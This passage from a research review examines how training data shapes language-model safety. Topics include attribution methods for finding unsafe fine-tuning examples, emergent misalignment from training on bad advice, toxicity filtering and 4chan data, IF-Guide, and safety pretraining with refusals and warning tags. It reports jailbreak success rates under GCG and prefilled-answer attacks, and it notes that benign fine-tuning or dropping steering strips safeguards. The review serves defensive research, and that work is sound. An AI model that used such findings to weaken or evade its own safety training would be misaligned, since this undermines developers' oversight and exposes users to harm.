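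A single fine-tuning example often changed several features at once, and for some examples the largest change was in a feature they were not meant to affect. According to Habibi and colleagues, retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. Apparently, even a correctly labelled example with a proper refusal to a harmful request can make the model worse.

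The simple model behind these scores is weak. On a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions of whether Llama would refuse were 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was 63.9% accurate, compared with 50%. Habibi and colleagues present the model as a rough guide to which features push towards refusal or compliance, and their explanations of individual examples need the same caution.

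### Finding a few unsafe examples among thousands

A developer collecting user conversations may take in a few harmful ones without noticing. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested whether attribution could find them. Their method, DABUF, compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of known unsafe answers.

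Long answers complicate this comparison because a harmful answer of several hundred words consists mostly of neutral phrases, which can outweigh the few harmful passages in the gradient. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was therefore used to flag fewer than 200 suspicious training examples. People checked these, and the ones they confirmed as unsafe served as the query for searching the rest of the data.

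The researchers hid unsafe examples among 41,573 harmless conversations. In one test they added 97 unsafe answers from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, along with 127 safe answers to toxic prompts. The unsafe answers made up 0.23% of the total by the paper's own counts, although it reports a share below 0.025%. The other test used 65 unsafe and 121 safe answers to XSTest prompts.

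On ToxicChat, DABUF found unsafe examples better than the classifiers did. It scored 52.0 on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 44.5 for WildGuard and 30.3 for Llama Guard. On the XSTest answers, WildGuard did better, scoring 85.9 to DABUF's 74.1. Pan and colleagues suggest that these answers resemble the explicitly harmful text WildGuard was trained on. The confirmed examples in DABUF's query came from the training data it was searching, so they should rank near the top and raise its score unless they are left out of the count.

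The team removed the 100 highest-ranked examples and retrained two models. The table gives the attack success rate on prompts held back from training.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat (%) | Llama 3 8B, XSTest (%) | Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat (%) | Gemma 2 9B, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 66.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 70 |
| With safe and unsafe answers added | 93.3 | 50 | 90.0 | 100 |
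| Same, after filtering with Llama Guard | 90.0 | 50 | 90.0 | 30 |
| Same, after filtering with WildGuard | 90.0 | 15 | 80.0 | 20 |
| Same, after filtering with DABUF | 86.7 | 5 | 66.7 | 15 |

DABUF produced the safest model in all four comparisons, beating WildGuard by one, two, four and one prompts. The pattern is consistent, but the test sets are small, with only 30 ToxicChat prompts and 20 XSTest prompts. In the retraining check by Jiao and colleagues, gradient attribution also improved safety more than WildGuard did, at least when the data contained no safe look-alikes.

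The rates for Gemma suggest that filtering only partly explains the improvement. Gemma was much safer after training on data filtered with DABUF (a rate of 15% on XSTest) than after training on harmless conversations alone (70%). The filtered data still contained most of the safe answers to harmful prompts, which the harmless conversations lacked. Those answers probably taught Gemma to refuse, and they may have had more effect with fewer unsafe answers to contradict them.

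After DABUF removed 100 examples from the training data, Llama still complied with 26 of the 30 ToxicChat prompts. Only about half of the removed examples were unsafe, so 46 of the 97 unsafe examples stayed in the data. Even when trained without any unsafe examples, Llama complied with 20 of the prompts.

### Which bad advice does the most damage

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code with hidden flaws made it harmful in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training prompts explained that the flawed code was for teaching. Later studies found the same effect after training on wrong medical advice and other narrow sets of bad examples, but no comparable effect from harmless versions of the same data.

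These studies generally treated the bad examples as interchangeable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some do more damage than others. The researchers used an adapter to fine-tune Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, then asked it 44 questions on other subjects. Some were about what the model would do if it ruled the world, and others described emergencies such as a child swallowing bleach. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Training on bad career advice raised the share of misaligned answers from under 5% to about 45%.

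The team scored every example for its influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different random starting points and data orders, far more often than the other studies here did.

| Examples removed from the career advice | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 45 |
| A random 20% | about 45 |
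| The 20% with the most influence | about 40 |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55 |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47 |

All of the training examples gave bad advice, but removing the least influential fifth made the model considerably worse, apparently because those examples had diluted the effect of the others. They were still unsafe to train on, since models trained only on low-influence examples also became misaligned.

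The researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate generally rose with influence across the whole range of scores. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential group and about 20 points lower for the least influential. Part of the difference is that some examples teach bad advice more effectively. Training on the least influential fifth also produced fewer bad answers about careers, just under 80% compared with about 95% for the full set.

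WildGuard, a safety classifier, was much less helpful for ranking the examples, and removing those it rated most harmful had no significant effect. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard told good from bad almost perfectly and better than EK-FAC did, but filtering with EK-FAC still worked at least as well. Recognising a harmful example is evidently a different task from predicting how much harm it will do in training.

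This result seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's test, in which the judge eliminated misalignment and EK-FAC barely helped. Half of Rosser and Lee's data was harmless, so a method could succeed just by separating good examples from bad ones. In most of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, every example was bad, and a method had to rank them by effect. The two teams also defined the behaviour differently. Paulo and colleagues had the misaligned model answer each question ten times and used the contrast between its better and worse answers as the query, which removes features that all the answers share. This may partly explain their better results with EK-FAC.

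Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence method also supports using attribution to find harmful examples. According to Paulo and colleagues, the method separates harmful from harmless data both in emergent misalignment experiments and in real datasets.

Nobody yet knows what makes some bad advice so damaging as training data. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety, overconfidence and potential for harm. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but the connection was moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

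The influential examples also differ between models. Two training runs of the same model ranked examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering Olmo 3's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model generally worked less well than using Olmo 3's own scores. A list of damaging documents compiled with one model may therefore be unreliable for another, and the same could be true of a list of web pages about crime.

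Emergent misalignment also differs from harmful compliance. Most of the test's 44 questions come from people who want harmless help, and the model fails by giving them dangerous or hostile answers. A model could do badly on this test and still refuse to help with fraud.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate harmful characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one of them. Crime fiction and abusive forum posts are plausible sources of such characters. But Paulo and colleagues scored only the fine-tuning examples, so their results cannot show which pretraining text these characters might come from.

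## How toxic text in pretraining affects a model's tone

A model's tone is separate from its willingness to help with a crime. Most research on tone concerns toxicity, meaning insults, slurs, threats and similar language. Researchers usually measure toxicity with classifiers trained on online comments that people have rated.

Many studies test models with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of unfinished pieces of web text. The model continues each piece, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. The project's early results suggested that a toxic tone is hard to remove with further training. Training on cleaner text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but their continuations of these prompts could still be toxic.

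### Filtering toxic text or labelling it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the text. They filtered for toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. The strictest filter discarded every document scoring above 0.3, which was 39% of C4. Compared with no filtering, it reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 41.8% to 19.8%.

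The filtered models were also worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. On the hardest test, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on general question answering fell by 2.7% on average, possibly because the filter left less text to learn from. A model trained without the least toxic 8% of documents recognised toxicity best, but its toxic output rose by about 16%.

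In the same study, researchers removed one source at a time from the Pile and trained a new model on the rest. Removing the legal text (court filings, judicial opinions and patents) raised toxic output by only 0.8%. Removing the books lowered it by 6.2%, although they made up only 7% of the data. Books contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source. Each change was measured in a single training run, so the small ones may be due to chance, and the books included far more than crime fiction. Still, court records don't seem to make a model abusive.

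Developers can also keep toxic text in the training data and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using a classifier's score for each sentence, in models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The best was conditional training, which puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before every sentence. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, and users then prompt it with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

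Filtering was second best at reducing toxicity but lowered the model's accuracy on language tests somewhat, whereas conditional training barely lowered it. Adding the labels only halfway through training worked less well than using them throughout. None of the five methods made a model fully robust, since an automated adversary was still finding more effective prompts after ten rounds. In both this study and Longpre and colleagues', the classifier that sorted the training text also scored the output, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

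### Adding 4chan posts

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also make toxicity easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture.

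To make the models less toxic, the team then tried instructing them to be respectful, steering them (shifting their activations away from toxicity as they write), supervised fine-tuning, and preference training. The table gives the average toxicity of the output from 0 to 100, first for prompts about demographic groups (from the ToxiGen dataset) and then for the web prompts described above. The last two columns give the model's loss on ordinary web text, where higher means worse predictions.

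| Correction | Group prompts, no 4chan | Group prompts, 10% 4chan | Web prompts, no 4chan | Web prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
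| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model pretrained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model pretrained without it when neither was corrected, but less toxic after any of the corrections. The result for preference training is the most practical, because developers already use this method and the extra loss was tiny. Preference training lowered toxicity on web prompts from 46.1 to 13.0 for the 4chan model, but only from 31.2 to 29.7 for the other model. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only about two points less toxic than the other.

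Steering damaged the 4chan model more than the other model, which makes the results for stronger steering look better than they are. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss, which is nearly 2.9 for both the 4chan model with medium steering and the other model with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on group prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on web prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

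Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose to about 10%. Above that share, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan. With fine-tuning and preference training, toxicity was lowest at a share of 10% or 15%. Li and colleagues warn that the best share probably depends on the size of the model and dataset.

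Ten per cent is also far more than ordinary web data contains. By Mendu and colleagues' count, pages promoting hate or violence make up 0.3% of both C4 and FineWeb. The "clean" model was therefore probably trained on some abuse, and the experiment can't show what happens when a model is trained on none. The experiment also didn't test polite forum posts for comparison, so some of the effect could come from adding informal conversation of any kind.

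### Why a clearer representation might help

Li and colleagues explain their result by how a model stores concepts. A model represents many features of a text, such as its language or its subject, as directions in its activations. It has more features than it has numbers to store them in, so some directions have to overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

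E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same or exactly opposite directions).

The team first studied this in a tiny model that had 12 features and four numbers to represent them. Even with perfect spacing, the average entanglement could not fall below 0.43. A group of features that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. As the team added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

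The argument for toxicity has three steps. A model that rarely sees abuse gains little from giving it a separate direction, so toxicity may share one with something more common, such as mentions of religious minorities. Steering then subtracts a multiple of the toxicity direction t from the activations:

a′ = a − αt

This also changes the model's representation of any other feature u by −α(t · u). If α is 10, the other feature shifts by 8 when the overlap is 0.8, but by only 2 when the overlap is 0.2. A larger correction is therefore possible before the model's other abilities suffer if its toxicity direction is more distinct. A distinct direction might also help preference training, since small changes to the weights can target it more easily, but the paper does not test this.

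To look for a clearer representation of toxicity in the Olmo models, the team trained linear probes to tell toxic from harmless text using the activations of each attention head (one of the small units that make up each layer). Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none. But the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more because steering acts on only the 30 most accurate heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about six toxic ones for the model without 4chan data and 11 for the model with it.

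The weak steering results fit this explanation well. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03, but lowered toxicity on group prompts by 33 points in the 4chan model and only 5 in the other. The explanation doesn't fit the strong steering results well, because a less entangled direction should have led to less damage, yet loss rose by 0.61 in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the other. The 10% peak is also hard to explain, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose to 25%. A clearer representation may well help, but something else must limit the benefit. Probe accuracy is only indirect evidence, since a probe can be accurate even when the direction it uses overlaps with others.

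### Penalising toxic tokens during training

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to stop models from picking up a toxic tone. They first used ordinary influence functions, with the EK-FAC approximation, to find the training examples that most encouraged toxic continuations. Removing up to 10% of the data this way and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data lowered toxicity by a third but made the model noticeably less fluent.

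They then changed the method in several ways. High-scoring documents were full of common words that would make any text more likely, so the team subtracted each document's influence on harmless continuations. They also scored tokens instead of whole documents, because a long page may contain only one abusive sentence:

score(token) = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token, θ)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients for toxic and harmless continuations. The method flags the top 1% of tokens, starting with documents that contain many of them, and also flags the token on either side of each. It stops when it has flagged 2% of the training text.

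The flagged tokens stay in the training data, but their part of the loss changes sign:

loss = −Σ log P(ordinary token) + λ Σ log P(flagged token)

With λ set to 1, training makes ordinary tokens more probable and flagged tokens less probable. A filter only keeps the model from learning that a slur is a likely next word, whereas this penalty teaches it that a slur is unlikely.

The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for four passes over a billion tokens of web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Reward-guided decoding uses a second model to steer the first model's word choice as it generates text, and it has no comparable perplexity figure.

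| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 attempts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 18.7 |
| Word-list filter | 44.8 | 18.5 |
| Toxicity-classifier filter | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| Preference training | 43.3 | 19.1 |
| Reward-guided decoding | 13.8 | – |
| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 22.2 |
| IF-Guide and preference training | 4.8 | 22.6 |
| IF-Guide and reward-guided decoding | 2.0 | – |

IF-Guide cut this measure of toxicity by a factor of 9 here, and by a factor of 7 to 10 across the four models the team pretrained. It also raised perplexity by 19%, which the researchers attribute partly to the small amount of training text. Fine-tuning finished models with the same penalty, including one with 12 billion parameters, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 11 and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%.

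The same classifier graded the output and selected the toxic examples used to compute the influence scores. The improvement was smaller under a different classifier, built to detect stereotypes and other subtle abuse, with the share of prompts that led to toxic output falling from 56.3% to 23.0%. IF-Guide still did better than every other single method on that measure.

Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take 145 hours on one high-end processor. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model, combined with other time-saving measures, took 7.5 hours, and its scores worked about as well for training the larger models. Switching the scoring model changed the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by at most 4.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the untreated model's 59% but not with IF-Guide's 6.5%. Still, these scores transferred better than scores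 for bad advice, which Paulo and colleagues found to differ considerably between models. This may be because abusive wording is easier for different models to score consistently.

### Before and after correction

Li and colleagues recommend adding toxic text and IF-Guide suppresses it, but the two studies mostly tested models at different points. IF-Guide's 6.5% figure comes from a model with no post-training, whereas 4chan data showed an advantage only after models were corrected. The studies agree about uncorrected models, where toxicity rose when Li and colleagues added 4chan posts and fell when Longpre and colleagues and Coalson and colleagues filtered out toxic documents.

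IF-Guide is also closer to adding toxic text than to filtering it. The model still reads the flagged tokens and uses them to predict what follows, so it can learn what abuse looks like. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that keeps toxic text in the model's context without rewarding the model for predicting it. Models trained this way became better at recognising toxic content and no more likely to produce it. Conditional training works on the same principle, so three methods suggest that a model can learn from toxic text without adopting its tone.

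The two studies disagree about what happens inside the model. Coalson and colleagues argue that their models avoid toxic concepts entirely. If Li and colleagues are right, that would leave later corrections nothing to act on. In the intermediate layers of an IF-Guide model, the average probability of toxic words never rose above 0.4%, which fits Coalson and colleagues' claim. But they also found a direction in the final layer that seems to suppress toxicity, and when they reversed it strongly enough, the model continued every test prompt with toxic text. The model could evidently still write abuse but also had a means of suppressing it.

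A developer's choice depends partly on whether the steering will stay in place. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. The 4chan model would then be more toxic than one trained without 4chan. This matters less for a company that runs its model on its own servers.

### From tone to harmful requests

Only one of these experiments measured compliance with harmful requests. Li and colleagues attacked their models with 200 AdvBench requests, adding strings of text that an algorithm had optimised to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the model trained without 4chan data and 82% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan data. The 4chan posts clearly changed the model's tone, raising average toxicity on web prompts by about half, but had no detectable effect on its compliance.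 However, the 80% success rate without them left little room for an increase.

Strong steering lowered the two rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance. Steering at that strength also damaged the 4chan model's writing more, and some attacks may have failed because the answers no longer made sense.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites the work of Longpre's and Li's teams as evidence that removing unwanted text makes correct refusals harder to train, though neither team measured refusals. In their own experiments, Rathi and Radford removed medical text and found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. Familiarity with abuse may help a model avoid an abusive tone, but a model apparently doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse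 questions about it.

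## Filtering, rewriting and adding refusals during pretraining

Developers can keep a harmful web page, delete it or change it. Maini and colleagues rewrote the mildly harmful pages in their pretraining text, turned the worst ones into examples of refusal, and then measured how the resulting models answered harmful requests. Few other experiments change the pretraining text and measure the effect on compliance.

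The models had 1.7 billion parameters and followed the published recipe for SmolLM2, a small open model. Most of their web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. The rest was mathematics, programming questions and text written by AI models.

### Scoring the pages

The team first scored every page from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe), then used the score to decide what to do with the page.

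| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No profanity, adult themes, violence or mention of illegal activity | Kept |
| 1 | Mild profanity, casual mention of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Mild medical, legal or financial advice, brief mention of politics or religion | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activity | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |
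| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |

GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, and the team used its scores to train a small classifier. To score the full text, they ran both this classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and took the higher score. This catches more unsafe pages but also flags more harmless ones. Some of the models the team rejected were far too strict. Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation, and a smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity.

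Unlike Mendu and colleagues' labels, these scores do not separate pages that discuss a crime from pages that promote it. A news story that mentions a robbery in passing would score 3. A detailed court judgment on charity fraud would probably score 4, only one point below a manual for committing it. The "safe" pages with a score of 0 therefore include almost no writing about crime.

### What happens to a harmful page

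Suppose a page explains how to run a fake charity and keep the donations. It scores 5, so a language model turns it into a dialogue in which a user asks for help setting up the charity. The assistant politely declines, describes the harm to donors, and may offer to explain how to register a real charity. Software then replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", for variety. The resulting dataset is called RefuseWeb.

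Next, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the dialogue as a short article like those on educational websites, perhaps about why charities depend on trust. These articles make up the Moral Education dataset. Neither the dialogue nor the article has to explain how the fraud works. A court judgment with a score of 4 would go through the same process and would probably lose most of its facts too.

Pages with scores from 1 to 3 went through recontextualisation, which keeps the facts but adds explanation and warnings. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote them using prompts chosen at random, which asked for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a conversation between a parent and child, or another format for children aged about 11 to 14. Every sentence had to be safe even when read alone. Early prompts produced bland summaries that left out important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The rewritten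 dataset, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens.

One of the paper's examples begins with the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard, and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The published extract leaves out the place and date, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption does not mention. Recontextualisation can evidently lose or alter facts while making the moral framing clearer.

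### Warning tags

The team also trained a version of the model on data in which unsafe passages contained a warning tag, a special token inserted at random positions at a rate of 5 per 100 tokens. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model learned to assign it a higher probability when a text was becoming harmful. That probability can be used to detect harmful text.

SafeBeam, a method for choosing the model's words, uses this alarm. It keeps several partial answers at once and considers ways to extend each by one token. For each candidate it calculates

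P(tag | prompt and answer so far)

SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable continuations from the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 25%, 2% and 1%, it discards the first two, even when they are the most natural continuations. Because it always discards half, it can remove good continuations from a harmless answer, and it keeps some candidates even when all of them are harmful.

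### How much each step helped

All the models then went through the same kind of instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the examples taught refusal. Even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the team finally fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see which would still refuse harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after this step, along with average accuracy on nine general tests where the paper reports it.

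| Pretraining text | ASR after benign fine-tuning (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Safest pages and rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | – |
| Same, plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | about 8 | – |

Each addition lowered the ASR, and every average accuracy the paper reports was within one percentage point of the raw-data model's. The model with moral education scored lower than the raw-data model on mathematics (4.7% against 7.0%) and trivia (33.3% against 35.2%), but higher on other tests.

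Moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten text and 8.5 for the refusal dialogues, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. These figures depend on the order of the steps. Moral education might have helped more if the model had not already seen the refusals the articles were based on.

The last row combines tags in pretraining, some tagged examples in instruction tuning, and SafeBeam. Adding tags only during instruction tuning was not enough, since a model trained that way had an ASR of about 30%.

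The table has no row for raw data plus refusals and moral education, so it doesn't show whether replacing the harmful pages helped or whether the extra lessons would have worked just as well with the original web text. The effect of the rewriting itself is also hard to isolate because an AI model with safety training wrote the new text. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, AI-written educational text with no particular focus on safety also helped preserve refusals on some tests.

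### Before and after safety tuning

The advantage of safety pretraining was already visible in the base models. When given the beginning of a harmful document to complete, the standard base model had an ASR of 44%, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning with refusal examples, every version had an ASR near zero, and the difference returned only after the mathematics training.

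Ordinary safety tuning was therefore enough to make even the model trained on raw web text refuse plain harmful requests. The 38.8% figure shows how easily further training weakens a small model's refusals, not how often a normally tuned assistant would give users harmful answers. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models and to anyone who releases model weights.

It is unclear exactly how much the standard model's attack success rate rose after mathematics training. Maini and colleagues describe every model's rate after safety tuning as near zero, but also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training. If it nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, it must have started at about 10%, which is low but not near zero.

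The researchers take the relapse as evidence that harmful behaviour learned in pretraining survives safety tuning. But the model trained only on the safest pages, which included hardly any harmful ones, relapsed more than the model trained on raw data. It should have relapsed less if the behaviour that returned came from harmful web pages. A simpler explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a model to do what it is asked, with refusal learned at the same time as an exception, and that further training on harmless tasks weakens the exception.

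### Why the safest pages gave a worse result

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, and it resembles Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained on some 4chan posts was easier to make polite. But filtering also changed things other than how much harmful text the model saw.

The filter also changed the subject matter of the training data. Pages with medical or legal advice can't score 0, and even brief mentions of politics or religion can count against a page. The filter excludes trial reports, fraud warnings and advice for victims, so the model may have done worse because it read fewer objections to crime. Filtering also meant training on fewer tokens or repeating the remaining pages more often.

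A difference in general ability is a less likely explanation, since the two models had almost identical average accuracy. Chance is harder to rule out, because the difference is only five percentage points and comes from comparing two pretraining runs, each followed by two further rounds of training that may have changed the model's refusals.

A fairer test would include a third model, trained after removing the same amount of harmless text on some other subject. If its ASR also rose, ignorance of harm could not be the whole explanation. Rathi and Radford's results also count against a general rule that filtering weakens refusals, because their models learned to refuse medical questions better after medical text was filtered out. However, Rathi and Radford removed one subject, while the score-0 filter removed parts of many.

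The result shows that removing harmful pages did not make this model safer. This is evidence against a simple link between training a model on text about crimes and the model helping with them.

### When to start

The original experiment changed the text from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, beginning with safe pages only. They then introduced the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Some models also received warning tags.

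With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained on safe pages throughout was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After mathematics training, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the lowest ASR at all three stages, presumably because the model had more training in predicting the tags. A classifier that separated safe from unsafe text by the model's activations also worked best for models trained with tags from the start.

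The researchers also tested a stronger attack, GCG, an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a request. Under ordinary sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference to how often GCG succeeded. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted GCG much better than the others, although a start at 0% had been best against plain requests.

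The result for safe pages resembles the surprising row in the earlier table, but that experiment compared safe pages with raw web text. Here no model trained on raw text, and every model except the safe-only one received safety lessons, so the safe-only model may have come last simply because it had no lessons. Sam and colleagues liken the safe-only model to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, but that study targeted a much narrower category, knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

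Timing and quantity are also hard to separate. A model that starts on the mixture containing safety lessons at 0% of training sees it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% sees it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself must matter, because more lessons did not always make a model safer. But the same pattern would appear if there were an ideal amount of safety text and the 0% model had exceeded it. Separating the two effects would require giving every model the same amount of safety text at different times.

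Every model that received safety lessons kept receiving them until the end of pretraining. Lu and colleagues found that safety text protected refusals better when it came last, so the lessons at the end could account for much of the advantage over training on safe pages alone. Stopping the lessons early in some models would have tested this, but the timing study did not include any such models.

Later starts slightly reduced the models' knowledge. Accuracy on trivia questions was 12.7% with a start at 0%, 10.0% at 20%, and about 6% with a start at 60% or no lessons. The rewritten pages probably preserved facts that the safe pages lacked. Average accuracy across seven tests differed by less than two percentage points.

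### Teaching a model to check its own text

*Beyond Safe Data* describes Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method that keeps the original text and adds safety verdicts throughout. Software divides each document into segments of up to 100 words, breaking between sentences where possible. A small safety classifier adds a verdict after each segment, either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, the software also inserts the marker at which a model stops generating text.

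The verdict always follows the text it describes, whereas Maini and colleagues' tags are placed at random and may come before the harmful part of a passage. A model trained on these verdicts learns to write them itself, so it needs no special decoding method. In one test, the researchers asked the model how to break into a car and supplied the first few characters of a harmful answer. The model finished one muddled sentence, labelled it as a non-violent illegal act, and stopped.

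The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Adding reflections cut the base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, and also adding a short hint about the next segment's content lowered it to 1.01%.

Reflections learned in pretraining carried over to the finished assistant only when its fine-tuning examples also contained them. The table shows how often models gave unsafe answers under two kinds of attack. One supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, and the other uses GCG on two sets of requests. SafeLM is the model that Maini and colleagues released.

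| Reflections included in | Supplied opening (%) | GCG, DirectHarm4 (%) | GCG, AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| SafeLM | 60.9 | 24.9 | 23.6 |

Fine-tuning alone produced more than four-fifths of the improvement against supplied openings. Also adding reflections to pretraining cut the remaining rate by more than half. The model that saw reflections in both stages identified 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model that saw them only in fine-tuning, so the benefit probably comes partly from practice at recognising harm.

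SafeLM did about as badly as the standard model on two of the three attacks, although all the models refused almost every direct request. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety pretraining, because SafeLM had six times as much pretraining and different fine-tuning examples. The SafeLM model tested may also not be the version with the best results, since the file name of the public assistant, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not warning tags.

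Reflection also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because the main fine-tuning tests used two precautions that someone who downloads the weights has no reason to take. The developer mixed 30 of its own examples into the new training data and changed the prompt format so that each answer began with a safety verdict. With both precautions, the attack success rate was zero after mathematics training and 7% after training on deliberately harmful examples. Without them, it was 20.75% and 79.5%.

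### Harmful answers from harmless facts

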